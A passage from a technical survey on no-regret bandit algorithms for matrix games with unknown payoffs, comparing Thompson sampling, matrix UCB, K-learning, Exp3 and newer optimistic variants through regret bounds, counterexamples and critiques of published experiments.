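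In self-play, matrix UCB and K-learning had low regret, and their strategies approached the uniform mixture fairly quickly. Thompson sampling also did well. The two copies of Exp3 kept circling the equilibrium, and their divergence from it levelled off.

Thompson sampling's losses rose sharply against a best-response opponent. Any learner's losses should rise somewhat against such an opponent, because they become proportional to the learner's own error instead of the product of both players' errors. Thompson sampling is more vulnerable than the others because each draw adds a new error to those already in the averages, and the opponent can respond to it.

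Switching from self-play to the best-response opponent made Thompson sampling fail, but it made Exp3's strategy approach equilibrium, though slowly. Exp3's regret bound explains this convergence. The opponent always picks the most damaging column, so the learner's loss in each round is exactly the amount by which its current strategy falls short of guaranteeing the value of the game. If the sum of these losses grows only like $\sqrt T$, the current strategy must be close to optimal in most rounds. In self-play, the same bound constrains only the average strategies.

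O'Donoghue and colleagues also let the learners with regret bounds play one another. Matrix UCB and K-learning both clearly beat Exp3, and matrix UCB had a slight advantage over K-learning. Exp3 has the better worst-case bound because its bound does not grow with the number of actions the opponent has. But it ignores which column produced a payoff, and it learned too slowly over 1,000 noisy rounds to benefit from that bound.

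### Ten actions against shifting or hostile conditions

In many applications the opponent is a circumstance that nobody controls. A doctor may choose a treatment before learning a relevant fact about the patient, or a company may place a server before knowing where requests will come from. O'Donoghue and colleagues model this as a robust bandit problem, in which the learner wants an acceptable result under every possible outcome. They generated a random game with ten actions for the learner and five outcomes for nature, drawing the payoffs from a normal distribution with mean 0.5.

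In one version, nature chose outcomes at random from a fixed distribution and switched to a new distribution every 50 rounds. In the other, a best-response opponent chose the outcome. Each run lasted 1,000 rounds, and the results are averages over 100 seeds.

| Learner | Negative returns, shifting nature | Mean return, shifting nature | Negative returns, best response | Mean return, best response |
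|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix Thompson sampling | 2.3% | 0.787 | 37.4% | 0.027 |
| Matrix UCB | 3.4% | 0.995 | 18.8% | 0.299 |
| K-learning | 0.7% | 0.935 | 5.1% | 0.421 |
| Exp3 | 9.0% | 1.092 | 19.5% | 0.180 |
| Naive Thompson sampling | 15.9% | 1.159 | 100.0% | −1.703 |
| Naive UCB | 14.1% | 1.269 | 100.0% | −1.710 |

The naive learners earned the most against shifting nature. This opponent was not adversarial, so an action that does well on average over many random distributions is a good choice even if it sometimes does badly. The naive learners were also riskier, with negative returns at least twenty times as often as K-learning.

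The naive learners had a negative return in every round against the best-response opponent. Naive UCB never mixes, so the opponent can pick the worst outcome for the learner's action. A mixed strategy protects the learner because no single outcome is bad for all the actions in the mixture. K-learning, by comparison, had a mean return of 0.421. No strategy can earn more than the value of the game against this opponent, so the value was at least 0.421, and the naive learners ended up more than 2 below it.

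Although naive Thompson sampling randomises, it scored almost exactly as badly as naive UCB, probably because the opponent responded to the action the learner had already drawn. An opponent that knew only the learner's probabilities would have done less damage. The poor scores of matrix Thompson sampling may have the same cause, since its strategy in each round also depends on a random draw. This explanation cannot apply to the 2×2 counterexample, because the opponent there plays the same column whatever the learner does.

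Matrix UCB and Exp3 had nearly the same share of negative returns against the best-response opponent, so matrix UCB's advantage there was in its mean return. The results cover only one type of random game, so they give little evidence of how the ranking would change with the size of the payoff matrix or the spread of the payoffs.

### What equilibrium play gives up against weak opponents

Against an opponent that plays rock, paper and scissors with fixed probabilities 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, Exp3 converges towards always playing rock. O'Donoghue and colleagues point out that matrix UCB and K-learning learn the uniform mixture instead. No opponent can exploit that mixture, but once the learners have settled, it earns 0.4 less per round here than always playing rock.

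In exchange, the equilibrium learner is protected against a stronger opponent. Suppose this opponent switches to paper after 1,000 rounds. By then, Exp3 has an estimated lead of about 400 for rock over scissors. Against paper, scissors gains 2 per round on rock, so Exp3 needs roughly 200 rounds to switch to scissors and loses about 1 in each of them. It is still ahead by about 200 overall. Whether that is better than the equilibrium learner's steady 0 depends on how much a long run of losses matters, which is the concern behind the robust bandit problem.

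Matrix UCB can still make such gains when the opponent never plays some actions. Against an opponent who plays only scissors, the learner has no data on the rock and paper columns, so their entries keep the initial bonus, about 5.8 in a 3×3 game with $T=1{,}000$. These values are too high for either column to affect the maximin calculation. The learner in effect runs ordinary UCB on the scissors column, settles on rock and wins 1 per round. Against an opponent who mixes only paper and scissors, it moves towards the mixture of rock and scissors that earns at least 1/3 per round.

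Matrix UCB also quickly stops pursuing these gains when they become risky. If the opponent who has played only scissors switches to paper late in the game, the inflated payoff of rock against paper falls below that of rock against scissors after about eight losses, and the learner begins to hedge. Exp3 would need half as many rounds as it had spent winning. So matrix UCB forgoes gains mainly against opponents who have played all of their actions, like the one with probabilities 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6.

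A learner's ability to exploit its opponent's weaknesses is also limited. Maiti and colleagues prove that in any 2×2 game with a unique, fully mixed equilibrium, some opponent can force external regret of order $\sqrt T$ on any learner, even one that knows the payoff table exactly, because the learner is still uncertain about the opponent's next move. They leave open whether one algorithm can exploit weak opponents by keeping external regret at order $\sqrt T$ while also keeping Nash regret polylogarithmic against strong ones.

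## Algorithms that combine random sampling with optimism

Thompson sampling can draw pessimistic payoff estimates, which an informed opponent can exploit, while matrix UCB inflates its estimate of every entry in the payoff matrix. Several algorithms compromise between the two by keeping a posterior or random draws and adding optimism to protect the learner.

### K-learning

K-learning uses the whole posterior instead of one draw from it. Write $a_i$ for row $i$ of the payoff table. Against an opponent who mixes with probabilities $y$, row $i$ earns $a_i\cdot y$ on average, and the learner is uncertain about this number. O'Donoghue and colleagues value the row at

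$$\tau\ln\mathbb E_t\big[e^{a_i\cdot y/\tau}\big],$$

where $\mathbb E_t$ averages over the posterior in round $t$ and $\tau>0$ is a parameter called the temperature. The exponential gives extra weight to those possible tables in which the row does well, so the value is never below the posterior mean. If the cells have independent normal posteriors with means $\hat A_{ij}$ and variances $s_{ij}^2$, it equals

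$$\sum_j\Big(\hat A_{ij}\,y_j+\frac{s_{ij}^2\,y_j^2}{2\tau}\Big).$$

The second term is a bonus for uncertainty, and a lower temperature makes it larger. The learner then finds the opponent's mixture and the temperature that minimise

$$\tau\ln\sum_{i=1}^m\mathbb E_t\big[e^{a_i\cdot y/\tau}\big],$$

and plays each row with probability proportional to its term in the sum. The problem is convex, so standard solvers handle it, and the learner does not need to know $T$.

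The minimum is an optimistic estimate of the value of the game. A learner who knew the table would earn $\max_i a_i\cdot y$ against $y$. The exponential of a maximum is at most the sum of the exponentials, so the expression above is at least the posterior mean of that maximum, which in turn is at least the posterior mean of $V$. The learner's strategy $x_t$ and the minimising pair also form a saddle point: replacing the minimising mixture by the opponent's actual one, and the temperature by any other, can only raise the estimate. The expected loss in round $t$ is therefore at most

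$$\frac1{2\tau}\sum_{i,j}\frac{x_{t,i}\,y_{t,j}}{\max(1,N_{ij})}+\tau\ln m .$$

Summed over the rounds, the double sum is at most $mn(1+\ln T)$ in expectation, because each visit to a cell raises its count. With $\tau$ falling like $1/\sqrt t$, the regret averaged over the prior is at most

$$2\sqrt{mnT\ln m\,(1+\ln T)} .$$

For a 3×3 game and 1,000 rounds this is about 559, compared with 776 for the published bound of matrix UCB.

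The proof assumes that the posterior of a cell narrows at least as fast as a normal distribution with variance $1/N_{ij}$. Normal priors with normal noise of variance 1 satisfy this, but other priors may not. If the prior makes a payoff equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the noisy observations happen to average 1/2, the posterior stays evenly split no matter how many observations there are.

In the game that defeats Thompson sampling, the unknown top-left payoff $r$ is 1 or −1 with equal probability. If $q$ is the opponent's probability of playing left, K-learning minimises

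$$\tau\ln\Big(\cosh\frac q\tau+e^{-(1-q)/\tau}\Big).$$

Since $\cosh$ is never below 1, the expression is always positive. It approaches 0 only as $q$ and $\tau$ both go to 0, and in that limit the bottom row's share vanishes and the learner plays top. If the opponent always plays right, the posterior never changes, so the learner repeats the same calculation and plays top forever, without loss.

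### Optimism about the average game

This success depends on the even prior. If the learner instead gives $r=1$ a prior probability of only 0.1, the minimum lies at $q\approx0.27$ and $\tau\approx0.28$, where the estimated value is −0.108 and the learner plays bottom with probability 0.108. If $r$ is in fact 1 and the opponent always plays right, the learner loses 0.108 per round and never learns that $r=1$. Thompson sampling would lose about four times as much, 0.45 per round, but K-learning's regret still grows in proportion to $T$, as it does for every prior probability of $r=1$ below 1/2.

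The estimate of −0.108 was optimistic in that it was well above −0.45, the value of the game averaged over the prior. But the true value is 0, and an opponent who knows this can exploit the difference.

O'Donoghue and colleagues' proof for K-learning covers only opponents whose strategy depends on nothing beyond the shared history, although they present the bound as valid against any opponent, including an informed one. The proof replaces the true table with its posterior mean when it computes how much the learner loses to the opponent's strategy, which is correct only under this restriction. In the example, if the opponent plays right when $r=1$ and mixes evenly when $r=-1$, K-learning's regret averaged over the prior is about 0.011 per round, so no bound of order $\sqrt T$ can hold without the restriction. The proof thus covers the same opponents as the later bound of Yueh and colleagues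 for plain Thompson sampling. Matrix UCB's guarantee is unaffected because it holds for every fixed table.

O'Donoghue and Lattimore (2021), in *Variational Bayesian Optimistic Sampling*, put K-learning and Thompson sampling into one framework. It starts from a fact about normal variables: given an event of probability $\pi$, the mean of a variable with standard deviation $\sigma$ rises by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln(1/\pi)}$, whatever the event. In an ordinary bandit, take the event that arm $i$ is the best. Its probability $\pi_i$ is exactly the probability with which Thompson sampling plays the arm, so

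$$\mathbb E_t\big[\max_i\mu_i\big]\;\le\;\sum_i\pi_i\Big(\hat\mu_i+\sigma_i\sqrt{2\ln(1/\pi_i)}\Big).$$

O'Donoghue and Lattimore call the set of strategies that satisfy this inequality the optimistic set. Their algorithm, VBOS, plays the strategy that maximizes the right-hand side. It resembles a UCB rule that gives larger bonuses to arms the learner rarely plays. K-learning solves the same problem with one temperature for all actions, whereas VBOS gives each action its own.

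For games, the left-hand side becomes the posterior mean of $V$, and the right-hand side becomes the inflated payoff that the strategy guarantees against every mixture. Any learner whose strategies stay in the set has a regret, averaged over the prior, of at most

$$\sqrt{2mnT\ln m\,(1+\ln T)} ,$$

again with normal priors and noise. The theorem explicitly requires that the opponent's strategy depend only on the history.

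Thompson sampling can leave the set in a game. With the even prior, a draw of $r=-1$ leads to the even mixture, whose inflated guarantee of −1/2 is below the expected value of −1/4. O'Donoghue and Lattimore connect this with Thompson sampling's linear regret, though they note that staying in the set is sufficient for low regret, not necessary. However, it is not sufficient against an informed opponent. Averaged over both possible draws, Thompson sampling plays top three quarters of the time. A learner who used the mixture (3/4, 1/4) in every round would have the same expected payoffs, including the loss of 1/4 per round when $r=1$. Yet this mixture belongs to the set, because its inflated guarantee is exactly −1/4. With the prior probability of 0.1, VBOS itself plays bottom about 22% of the time. It is more vulnerable here than K-learning because its estimate of the value is tighter.

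Both rules nevertheless do well in experiments with informed opponents. In a random 50×50 game, VBOS had the lowest regret of five learners against a best-response opponent, closely followed by K-learning. However, the payoffs were drawn from the learners' own prior, so the experiment was not designed to test games that are unlikely under that prior.

### Taking the highest of several draws

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) keep the random draws but correct them in *Optimistic Thompson Sampling for No-Regret Learning in Unknown Games*. Their learner keeps a posterior for the payoff in every cell but never computes an equilibrium. After the opponent plays a column, the learner samples a payoff for each of its own actions in that column, including those it did not play. It passes these samples to an algorithm designed for full information, such as Hedge or regret matching. Hedge multiplies each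 action's weight by an exponential of its payoff. Regret matching adds up how much better each action would have done than the learner's own strategy, and plays the actions with positive totals in proportion to those totals.

With one draw per payoff, regret matching can get stuck. Li and colleagues show this in the game

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&1-\Delta\\1-\Delta&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad 0<\Delta<1,$$

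against a best-response opponent. At equilibrium both players mix evenly, and the value is $1-\Delta/2$. The learner starts with an even mixture. After the first set of imagined payoffs, one row has a positive total and the other a negative one, so the learner switches to a single row. Say it is the bottom one. The opponent answers with left, and the learner receives $1-\Delta$.

From now on the learner gets data only from the bottom-left cell, and it soon estimates that payoff accurately. The top-left cell has payoff 1, but the learner has no data on it and draws its payoff from the prior, a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. On average, the top row therefore looks worse by nearly $1-\Delta$ in every round. The running total of these differences is a random walk with a downward drift, so it may never become positive. For $\Delta=0.1$ and an assumed noise variance of 0.1, Li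 and colleagues calculate a probability of at least 0.54 that the players stay in this cell forever. This figure only makes sense as the probability of staying once they are there, because the game has two such traps and, by symmetry, the probability of ending up in either one cannot exceed 1/2 at the start. A trapped learner loses $\Delta$ per round relative to always playing top, and $\Delta/2$ relative to the value of the game.

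Optimistic Thompson sampling makes $M$ independent draws for each payoff, keeps the highest and clips it to the range from 0 to 1. A single draw for the top-left cell exceeds 0.9 with probability 0.18, but the highest of ten does so with probability 0.87. The highest draw averages about 0.95 after clipping, while the imagined payoff of the bottom-left cell settles at 0.9 as its posterior narrows. The top row's total eventually turns positive, and the learner tries that row and sees the payoff of 1.

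The general argument splits the learner's shortfall against any action $i$ into three parts. Let $I$ be the action the learner played, $j$ the opponent's column and $\tilde R$ the imagined payoffs. Then

$$A_{ij}-A_{Ij}=\big(\tilde R_i-\tilde R_I\big)+\big(A_{ij}-\tilde R_i\big)+\big(\tilde R_I-A_{Ij}\big).$$

The full-information algorithm limits the sum of the first part to order $\sqrt{T\ln m}$ for Hedge and $\sqrt{mT}$ for regret matching. The last part is the overestimate in the cell just visited, which shrinks with further visits. The middle part is positive only if the imagined payoff is below the true payoff. Li and colleagues require the probability of such an underestimate to be at most of order $1/\sqrt T$ in each round, a condition they call sufficient optimism, so the middle part contributes at most order $\sqrt T$ in total. For a table of unrelated payoffs, the external regret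 is of order $\sqrt{mnT}$, up to logarithmic factors. When both players learn this way, their average strategies therefore approach equilibrium, which does not follow from a bound on Nash regret alone.

This proof, too, assumes that the opponent's action depends on the true table only through the history, which the best-response opponent in the example violates. But the assumption is easy to drop here by using confidence bounds that hold for all cells and all visit counts at once, as in the proof for matrix UCB. The proof then works whatever the opponent knows, and the regret bound should grow only by logarithmic factors.

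The theory requires a very large number of draws, $M$. With two actions and 10,000 rounds, the formula of Li and colleagues gives an $M$ of about 8,000. The highest of 8,000 normal draws lies about 3.8 standard deviations above the mean and varies by only about 0.3, so it behaves almost like a fixed upper confidence bound. In their tests, Li and colleagues tried only 10, 20 and 30 draws and found little difference in performance.

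### Noise around an upper confidence bound

Lin (2025), in *Randomised Optimism via Competitive Co-Evolution for Matrix Games with Bandit Feedback*, arrives at a similar design from evolutionary algorithms, which improve a solution by varying it at random and keeping the better version. The algorithm, CoEBL, is for games with $m$ actions per player. In each round it computes

$$\tilde A_{ij}=\hat A_{ij}+\sqrt{\frac{c\ln(2T^2m^2)}{N_{ij}+1}}+\frac{z_{ij}}{N_{ij}},$$

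where $z_{ij}$ is a fresh standard normal variable, $c$ is a constant and an unvisited cell counts as having one visit. It finds a maximin strategy of this table and compares its guaranteed payoff there with that of the previous strategy. The new strategy replaces the old one only if it scores strictly higher.

The comparison only breaks ties between the old and new strategies. The new strategy is a maximin strategy of the current table, so the old one can at most tie with it, and the learner plays a maximin strategy of that table whichever one it selects.

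For payoffs between 0 and 1, noise no heavier-tailed than a normal variable with variance 1, $c\ge8$ and $T\ge2m^2$, Lin proves that the Nash regret against any opponent is at most

$$2\sqrt{2c\,m^2T\ln(2T^2m^2)} .$$

The bound grows at the same rate as matrix UCB's, and the proof follows the same steps, because every entry of $\tilde A$ is at least the true payoff with high probability. The constant is larger, and for a 3×3 game with $c=8$ the bound falls below one unit per round only after about 12,500 rounds. Lin conjectures that a smaller $c$ would be enough, which is plausible because the proof requires $c=8$ only for cells with very few visits. Lin's rock-paper-scissors experiments used $c=2$, which the theorem does not cover.

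One step of the proof incorrectly assumes that the random term has an expected value of zero in the cell the players choose, even though the learner chooses its strategy after seeing that term. The error does not change the growth rate, because the noise in a cell shrinks like $1/N_{ij}$ and its total over all visits is only of order $m^2$ times a power of $\ln T$.

Lin concludes from the theorem that it may not matter for regret guarantees whether optimism is deterministic or random, though that depends on what "random" means. The table compares the size of the terms for a 3×3 game with $T=1{,}000$ and $c=8$. It also shows the spread of an ordinary Thompson draw under a flat prior and noise of variance 1.

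| Visits to the cell | CoEBL's bonus | Standard deviation of CoEBL's noise | Standard deviation of a Thompson draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.17 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 3.49 | 0.1 | 0.32 |
| 100 | 1.15 | 0.01 | 0.1 |

After one visit to a cell, CoEBL's noise would have to fall eight standard deviations below its mean to cancel the bonus. After 100 visits, it would have to fall 115 standard deviations below. A Thompson draw has no bonus and falls below the average half the time. CoEBL is therefore close to matrix UCB with bonuses about twice as wide and a small random disturbance. The theorem shows that the guarantee still holds with this disturbance, but not that randomness can replace the bonus. In the game that defeats Thompson sampling, CoEBL plays top in almost every round because of the bonus on the unseen cell, just as matrix UCB does.

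### How often a draw may be pessimistic

These results point to a common condition for learners that solve an estimated game. Let $C_t$ be the table the learner solves in round $t$. The learner corrects overestimates in the column the opponent plays by visiting those entries. But if the value of $C_t$ is below $V$, the learner may never observe anything that corrects the error, so it has to make such underestimates rare from the start.

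Let $p_t$ be the probability that $C_t$ has a value below $V$, given the true table and whatever data the opponent has let the learner collect. If payoffs span a range of 1, the rounds where this happens add at most $\sum_t p_t$ to the expected regret. With $p_t\le1/\sqrt t$, this sum is at most $2\sqrt T$, which does not change the order of the regret. A constant $p_t$ allows regret proportional to $T$. So it is not enough for the draws to be optimistic on average, whether over rounds, as with Thompson sampling, or over possible tables, as with K-learning.

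Taking the highest of $M$ draws in the game with $r=\pm1$ shows how much correction this requires. With the even prior, all $M$ draws equal −1 with probability $2^{-M}$, and the learner then mixes evenly and loses 1/2. The expected loss per round is 1/4 for $M=1$, which is plain Thompson sampling, and about 0.0005 for $M=10$. The latter is negligible over 1,000 rounds but adds up to 488 over a million, and regret grows linearly for any fixed $M$. To keep the total at order $\sqrt T$, the learner must let $M$ grow at least like $\tfrac12\log_2 t$. The learner must also widen the draws no more than necessary, because a bonus that did not shrink with visits would keep $p_t$ at zero but still lead to linear regret through the overestimates.

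The condition protects the learner against opponents who know more than it does. Self-play can succeed without it. Nash-TS does so in games with a unique equilibrium, even though pessimistic draws stay common throughout. In self-play, both players act on the same mistaken table, so neither can use what it knows to keep the other away from the cell that would correct the mistake.

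## How the number of actions affects convergence

Most examples so far have had two or three actions per player. All the guarantees weaken as the number of actions grows. The bound for matrix UCB grows with the number of cells in the payoff table, and the bound for Exp3 grows with the number of the learner's own actions. The duality gap of Nash-TS depends mainly on how many actions are played with positive probability at equilibrium.

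### What each bound counts

Matrix UCB's Nash regret is at most of order $\sqrt{mnT}$, up to logarithmic factors. The factor $\sqrt{mn}$ comes from the last step of the proof, which sums the bonuses of the visited cells and allows for the worst case, where the players visit all cells equally often. If play in a 50×50 game soon settled into a 3×3 block, the sum of $\sqrt{N_{ij}}$ over all cells, where $N_{ij}$ is the number of visits to cell $(i,j)$, would be close to $3\sqrt T$ instead of $50\sqrt T$. The actual regret can therefore be far below the bound in a large game whose equilibrium uses few actions.

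For a learner with $m$ actions, Exp3's external regret over $T$ rounds is at most of order $\sqrt{mT\ln m}$. If the opponent's number of actions doubles, matrix UCB needs about twice as many rounds for its bound to guarantee the same average regret, while Exp3's bound does not change.

For Nash-TS, the exact coefficient of $\sqrt T$ is of order $\sigma\sqrt{d\ln d}$ if both players mix uniformly over $d$ actions, however many other actions the game has. For games with $m$ actions per player, the lower bound of Abe and colleagues grows like $\sigma\sqrt{mT\ln m}$ once $T$ is large. Nash-TS matches this growth when the equilibrium is uniform over all $m$ actions, and in this sense its growth is the best possible.

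The actions outside the support affect only the logarithmic term, but that term can be large. With the noise and the geometry of the game held fixed, the bound of Abe and colleagues gives it a coefficient of order

$$d\,(m+n-2d)\,(1+\ln mn)^3 .$$

In a 50×50 game with $d=3$, the first two factors multiply to 282 and the third is nearly 700. These factors probably greatly overstate the difficulty, since Nash-TS did well in the tests with 25 and 50 actions, but the theory does not guarantee that a large game with a small support is as easy as a small game. Holding the geometry fixed is also a strong assumption, because adding actions often brings some payoffs closer together, and Nash-TS then needs more data to rank them. Nash-TS also starts by playing every cell once, which takes 2,500 rounds in a 50×50 game.

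### How many rounds this means

The table shows how many rounds each result requires for an average of 0.1 per round, with noise of standard deviation 1. The Nash-TS figures assume a uniform equilibrium over all actions. The Exp3 figures use the bound with constant 2.63, which requires every observed payoff, including noise, to lie between 0 and 1.

| Result | Quantity that averages 0.1 | 3×3 game | 50×50 game |
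|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix UCB, published upper bound | Nash regret against any opponent | 93,000 | 44 million |
| Exp3, upper bound | External regret against any opponent | 2,300 | 135,000 |
| Nash-TS, asymptotic formula | Duality gap in self-play | 6,900 | 810,000 |

The algorithms cannot be ranked by these numbers, because the first two rows are worst-case guarantees, which actual play may beat by a wide margin, while the third estimates the average outcome in one kind of game. The rows also measure different quantities. Nash regret can be zero when both players are far from equilibrium, whereas the duality gap cannot. Matrix UCB's figures rise to about 870,000 and 380 million with the larger constant that its proof actually supports.

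If both players use Exp3, the gap of their average strategies is the sum of their two average regrets. Guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.1 therefore takes four times as many rounds as guaranteeing that one player's average regret is at most 0.1. That is about 9,100 rounds for the smaller number of actions and 540,000 for the larger.

The Nash-TS figures come from setting $2\Lambda/\sqrt T$ equal to 0.1 and solving for $T$, where $\Lambda$ is $2\sigma\sqrt{2d}$ times the expected maximum of $d$ standard normal variables. That expected maximum is 0.56 for $d=2$, 0.85 for $d=3$ and 2.25 for $d=50$. For $d=2$ this gives about 2,000 rounds. The number of rounds is proportional to $\sigma^2$, so all the round counts would be 25 times smaller at the noise level of 1/5 that Abe and colleagues used. The gap in the current round is half the running average, so it reaches 0.1 in a quarter as many rounds.

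The formula is exact only in the limit, and a game with 50 actions is still some way from that limit after 810,000 rounds. In the 50-action version of the matching game, the row player earns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, and at equilibrium both players choose each action with probability 0.02. After 810,000 rounds, each cell has had about 324 visits, and the errors in a sampled table shift each probability by about 0.011. In a typical round, one or two of the 50 actions would therefore drop out of a player's strategy, while the formula assumes that all of them stay in. The figure of 810,000 is a rough guide.

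### Experiments with up to 128 actions

Lin tested how well CoEBL performs in larger games. CoEBL adds a bonus and a small random term to each estimated payoff. Lin also tested matrix UCB, Exp3 and a version of Exp3-IX, which is similar to Exp3 but adds a small amount to the probabilities it divides by to make its estimates less extreme. Each run lasted up to 3,000 rounds, with normally distributed noise of variance 1, and Lin averaged the results over 50 random seeds.

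In rock-paper-scissors, CoEBL and matrix UCB approached the uniform equilibrium at a similar speed in self-play. Exp3-IX approached it much more slowly, and Exp3 moved away from it. When CoEBL played against matrix UCB, it led by between 5 and 10 points after 2,000 rounds, or less than 0.005 points per round.

The larger games have $2^n$ actions per player, with $n$ from 2 to 7. Each action is a string of $n$ bits. In Diagonal, the player with more ones in their string wins 1 from the other, and equal numbers of ones give a tie. In BiggerNumber, the players read their strings as binary numbers and the larger number wins. With $n=2$, Diagonal has the payoff table

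$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0&-1&-1&-1\\1&0&0&-1\\1&0&0&-1\\1&1&1&0\end{pmatrix},$$

with the actions in the order 00, 01, 10, 11. In both games, the string of all ones is never worse than any other action, and the only equilibrium is for both players to choose it. The games are large but strategically simple, since the players never need to mix.

Lin measured the distance from equilibrium by total variation, which here is each player's probability of choosing anything other than all ones. All ones is always a best response and beats every other string, so its payoff against any strategy is the probability that the opponent plays something else. The duality gap is the sum of the two players' best-response payoffs, because their current payoffs cancel. In these two games, it therefore equals the sum of the two total variation distances.

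In self-play, CoEBL converged to the equilibrium for $n=2$ and 3 in Diagonal and for $n=2$, 3 and 4 in BiggerNumber, but not in larger games. Matrix UCB and the two Exp3 variants did not converge at any size, even with four actions per player.

Lin also played the other algorithms against CoEBL. The table shows Lin's figures for how much each lost to it in total at the three smallest sizes.

| CoEBL's opponent | Diagonal, $n=2$ | $n=3$ | $n=4$ | BiggerNumber, $n=2$ | $n=3$ | $n=4$ |
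|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exp3 | 2,643 | 2,549 | 2,249 | 2,646 | 2,538 | 2,241 |
| Exp3-IX | 2,296 | 1,700 | 1,443 | 2,273 | 1,800 | 1,551 |
| Matrix UCB | 16 | 88 | 193 | 8 | 10 | 42 |

The results for Exp3 look wrong. A player who chose among the four actions at random would lose at most 3/4 per round, or 2,250 in total, even if CoEBL played all ones from the first round. Exp3 lost about 2,640, and Exp3-IX lost slightly more than 2,250. Noisy payoffs can slow these algorithms down but should not make them favor the worse actions. Lin reimplemented all the algorithms because earlier work had not released code, so the implementation may contain an error. Until somebody finds the cause, these results are weak evidence about how Exp3 performs with many actions.

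Matrix UCB's losses are more plausible, though some are too small to be strong evidence. If the totals include the payoff noise, as they do in Lin's formula, that noise alone gives each average over 50 runs a standard error of about 7.7. The deficits of 8 and 10 in BiggerNumber would then be within ordinary chance variation, as would CoEBL's lead in rock-paper-scissors. The deficits in Diagonal for $n=3$ and 4 are clearly larger than chance would explain.

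### What the regret curves measured

For self-play, Lin defines absolute regret as the sum of $|V-r_t|$, where $r_t$ is the noisy payoff of round $t$. The plots cannot show this quantity. A standard normal variable has an average absolute value of about 0.8, so two players at a pure equilibrium would accumulate about 2,400 over 3,000 rounds from noise alone, and the curve would be a straight line. But in the plots for up to 16 actions, the axis labels go no higher than 200.

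Removing the noise from the payoffs is not enough to resolve the discrepancy. In rock-paper-scissors, two players at equilibrium each get a payoff of 1 or −1 in two thirds of the rounds, which would add up to 2,000 in absolute terms. Lin most likely plotted the difference between the value of the game and the expected payoff of the two strategies, which is how O'Donoghue and colleagues define absolute regret.

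Absolute regret is particularly uninformative here because all three games are symmetric, so two copies of an algorithm that learn similar strategies have low absolute regret even if those strategies are poor. This explains how matrix UCB's regret could grow slowly in runs where it failed to converge. The total variation distances are better evidence of convergence.

Lin also compares the regret with a "theoretical bound" of $0.1\sqrt{K^2T}$, where $K$ is the number of actions per player. For $K=4$ and 3,000 rounds, this is about 22. The bound Lin proves is over 7,700 in this case, which is more than a player could lose. Both bounds grow at the same rate, but the constant 0.1 does not come from the proof.

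### Did the algorithms simply run out of time?

With $n=7$, the payoff table has 16,384 cells. The players sample at most 18% of them in 3,000 rounds, so an algorithm that estimates each cell separately has little chance of converging to equilibrium.

A rough count shows about how many rounds the smaller games require. When both players are at the all-ones equilibrium, the row player stops trying another row once that row's inflated payoff against all ones, −1 plus the bonus, falls below the equilibrium cell's inflated payoff. Once the equilibrium cell's own bonus is small, this requires the other cell's bonus to be less than 1. With matrix UCB, a cell's bonus falls below 1 after about $2\ln(2K^2T^2)$ visits, or 39 for $K=4$. With the wider bonus that Lin chose for CoEBL in these games, it takes four times as many visits. The players must rule out $K-1$ rows and $K-1$ columns in this way.

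| $n$ | Actions per player | Cells | Rounds to rule out the alternatives, matrix UCB | The same for CoEBL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 16 | 230 | 930 |
| 3 | 8 | 64 | 580 | 2,300 |
| 4 | 16 | 256 | 1,300 | 5,300 |
| 5 | 32 | 1,024 | 2,900 | 12,000 |
| 7 | 128 | 16,384 | 13,000 | 54,000 |

The count ignores errors in the averages and visits to other cells, but it fits CoEBL's results fairly well. It predicts that with 3,000 rounds CoEBL should converge at $n=3$ and fail at $n=4$, as it did in Diagonal. In BiggerNumber, CoEBL converged up to $n=4$. It may have failed in the larger games because the runs were short and the exploration bonus was wide, and it could well have converged in a longer experiment.

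The same count does not explain why matrix UCB failed with four actions. It should have needed only a few hundred rounds, and it has a narrower bonus than CoEBL, which did converge. Lin reports that when matrix UCB played against CoEBL in Diagonal, the pair reached or came close to equilibrium even for $n=4$. With $n=2$, matrix UCB lost only 16 points to CoEBL in 3,000 rounds, although every action other than all ones loses a full point against an opponent who plays all ones. So the problem seems to arise when two copies of matrix UCB play each other.

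One possible cause is that the two copies of matrix UCB switch actions at the same time. Suppose both have been playing 11, and neither has much data on how 01 does against it. If the bonus makes 01 attractive to both at the same moment, both switch and play (01, 01). The result is a tie, which is worth the value of the game, and neither player learns how 01 does against 11. CoEBL's random terms differ between the two players, so one is more likely to switch while the other stays, which lets them observe 01 against 11. This is only a conjecture, and payoff noise should break the pattern in the same way, since it also gives the two players different estimates. Repeating the four-action runs with a small random disturbance added to matrix UCB's table would test the conjecture.

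### Random games with 50 actions

Li and colleagues ran much longer experiments, with 10 million rounds per run and results averaged over 100 runs. They generated games with 10, 50, 70 and 100 actions per player, drew every payoff uniformly between −1 and 1, and added normal noise of variance 0.1. If the players spread their play evenly in a 50×50 game, they would visit each cell 4,000 times, compared with 12 times in Lin's games with 16 actions.

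They compared two ways of estimating the payoffs of actions the learner did not play. The first is importance weighting, which Exp3 uses and which divides each observed payoff by the probability of the action. The second uses the opponent's action and an optimistic estimate for each cell of the payoff matrix, either an upper confidence bound or the highest of several posterior draws. They combined each kind of estimate with Hedge and with regret matching, which turn the estimated payoffs into a strategy. Their baseline was the best of several versions of Exp3, so the comparison is fairer to Exp3 than Lin's.

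In 50×50 games, the new methods reached an average regret of 0.1 in less than a tenth of the rounds that conventional methods needed. In self-play, the algorithms that used the opponent's actions did much better than those that used importance weighting, especially in the smaller games. Algorithms converged faster with posterior draws than with confidence bounds, and regret matching reduced the average regret earlier than Hedge. The ranking was similar against a best-response opponent.

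These results are the opposite of what the worst-case bounds suggest. For an unstructured 50×50 table, the bound for the optimistic methods grows like $\sqrt{2500\,T}$ up to logarithmic factors, and Exp3's grows like $\sqrt{196\,T}$, yet Exp3 was slower. One reason is that importance weighting makes Exp3's estimates very noisy for low-probability actions. When it plays an action that has probability 1/50, it multiplies the observed payoff by 50. The optimistic methods must learn more cells, but they can reuse an observation whenever the opponent plays the same column again.

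These experiments measure average regret, so the self-play results apply to the players' average strategies, not their strategies in any given round. If each player's average external regret is 0.1, the duality gap of the average strategies is at most 0.2.

### When the payoffs have a pattern

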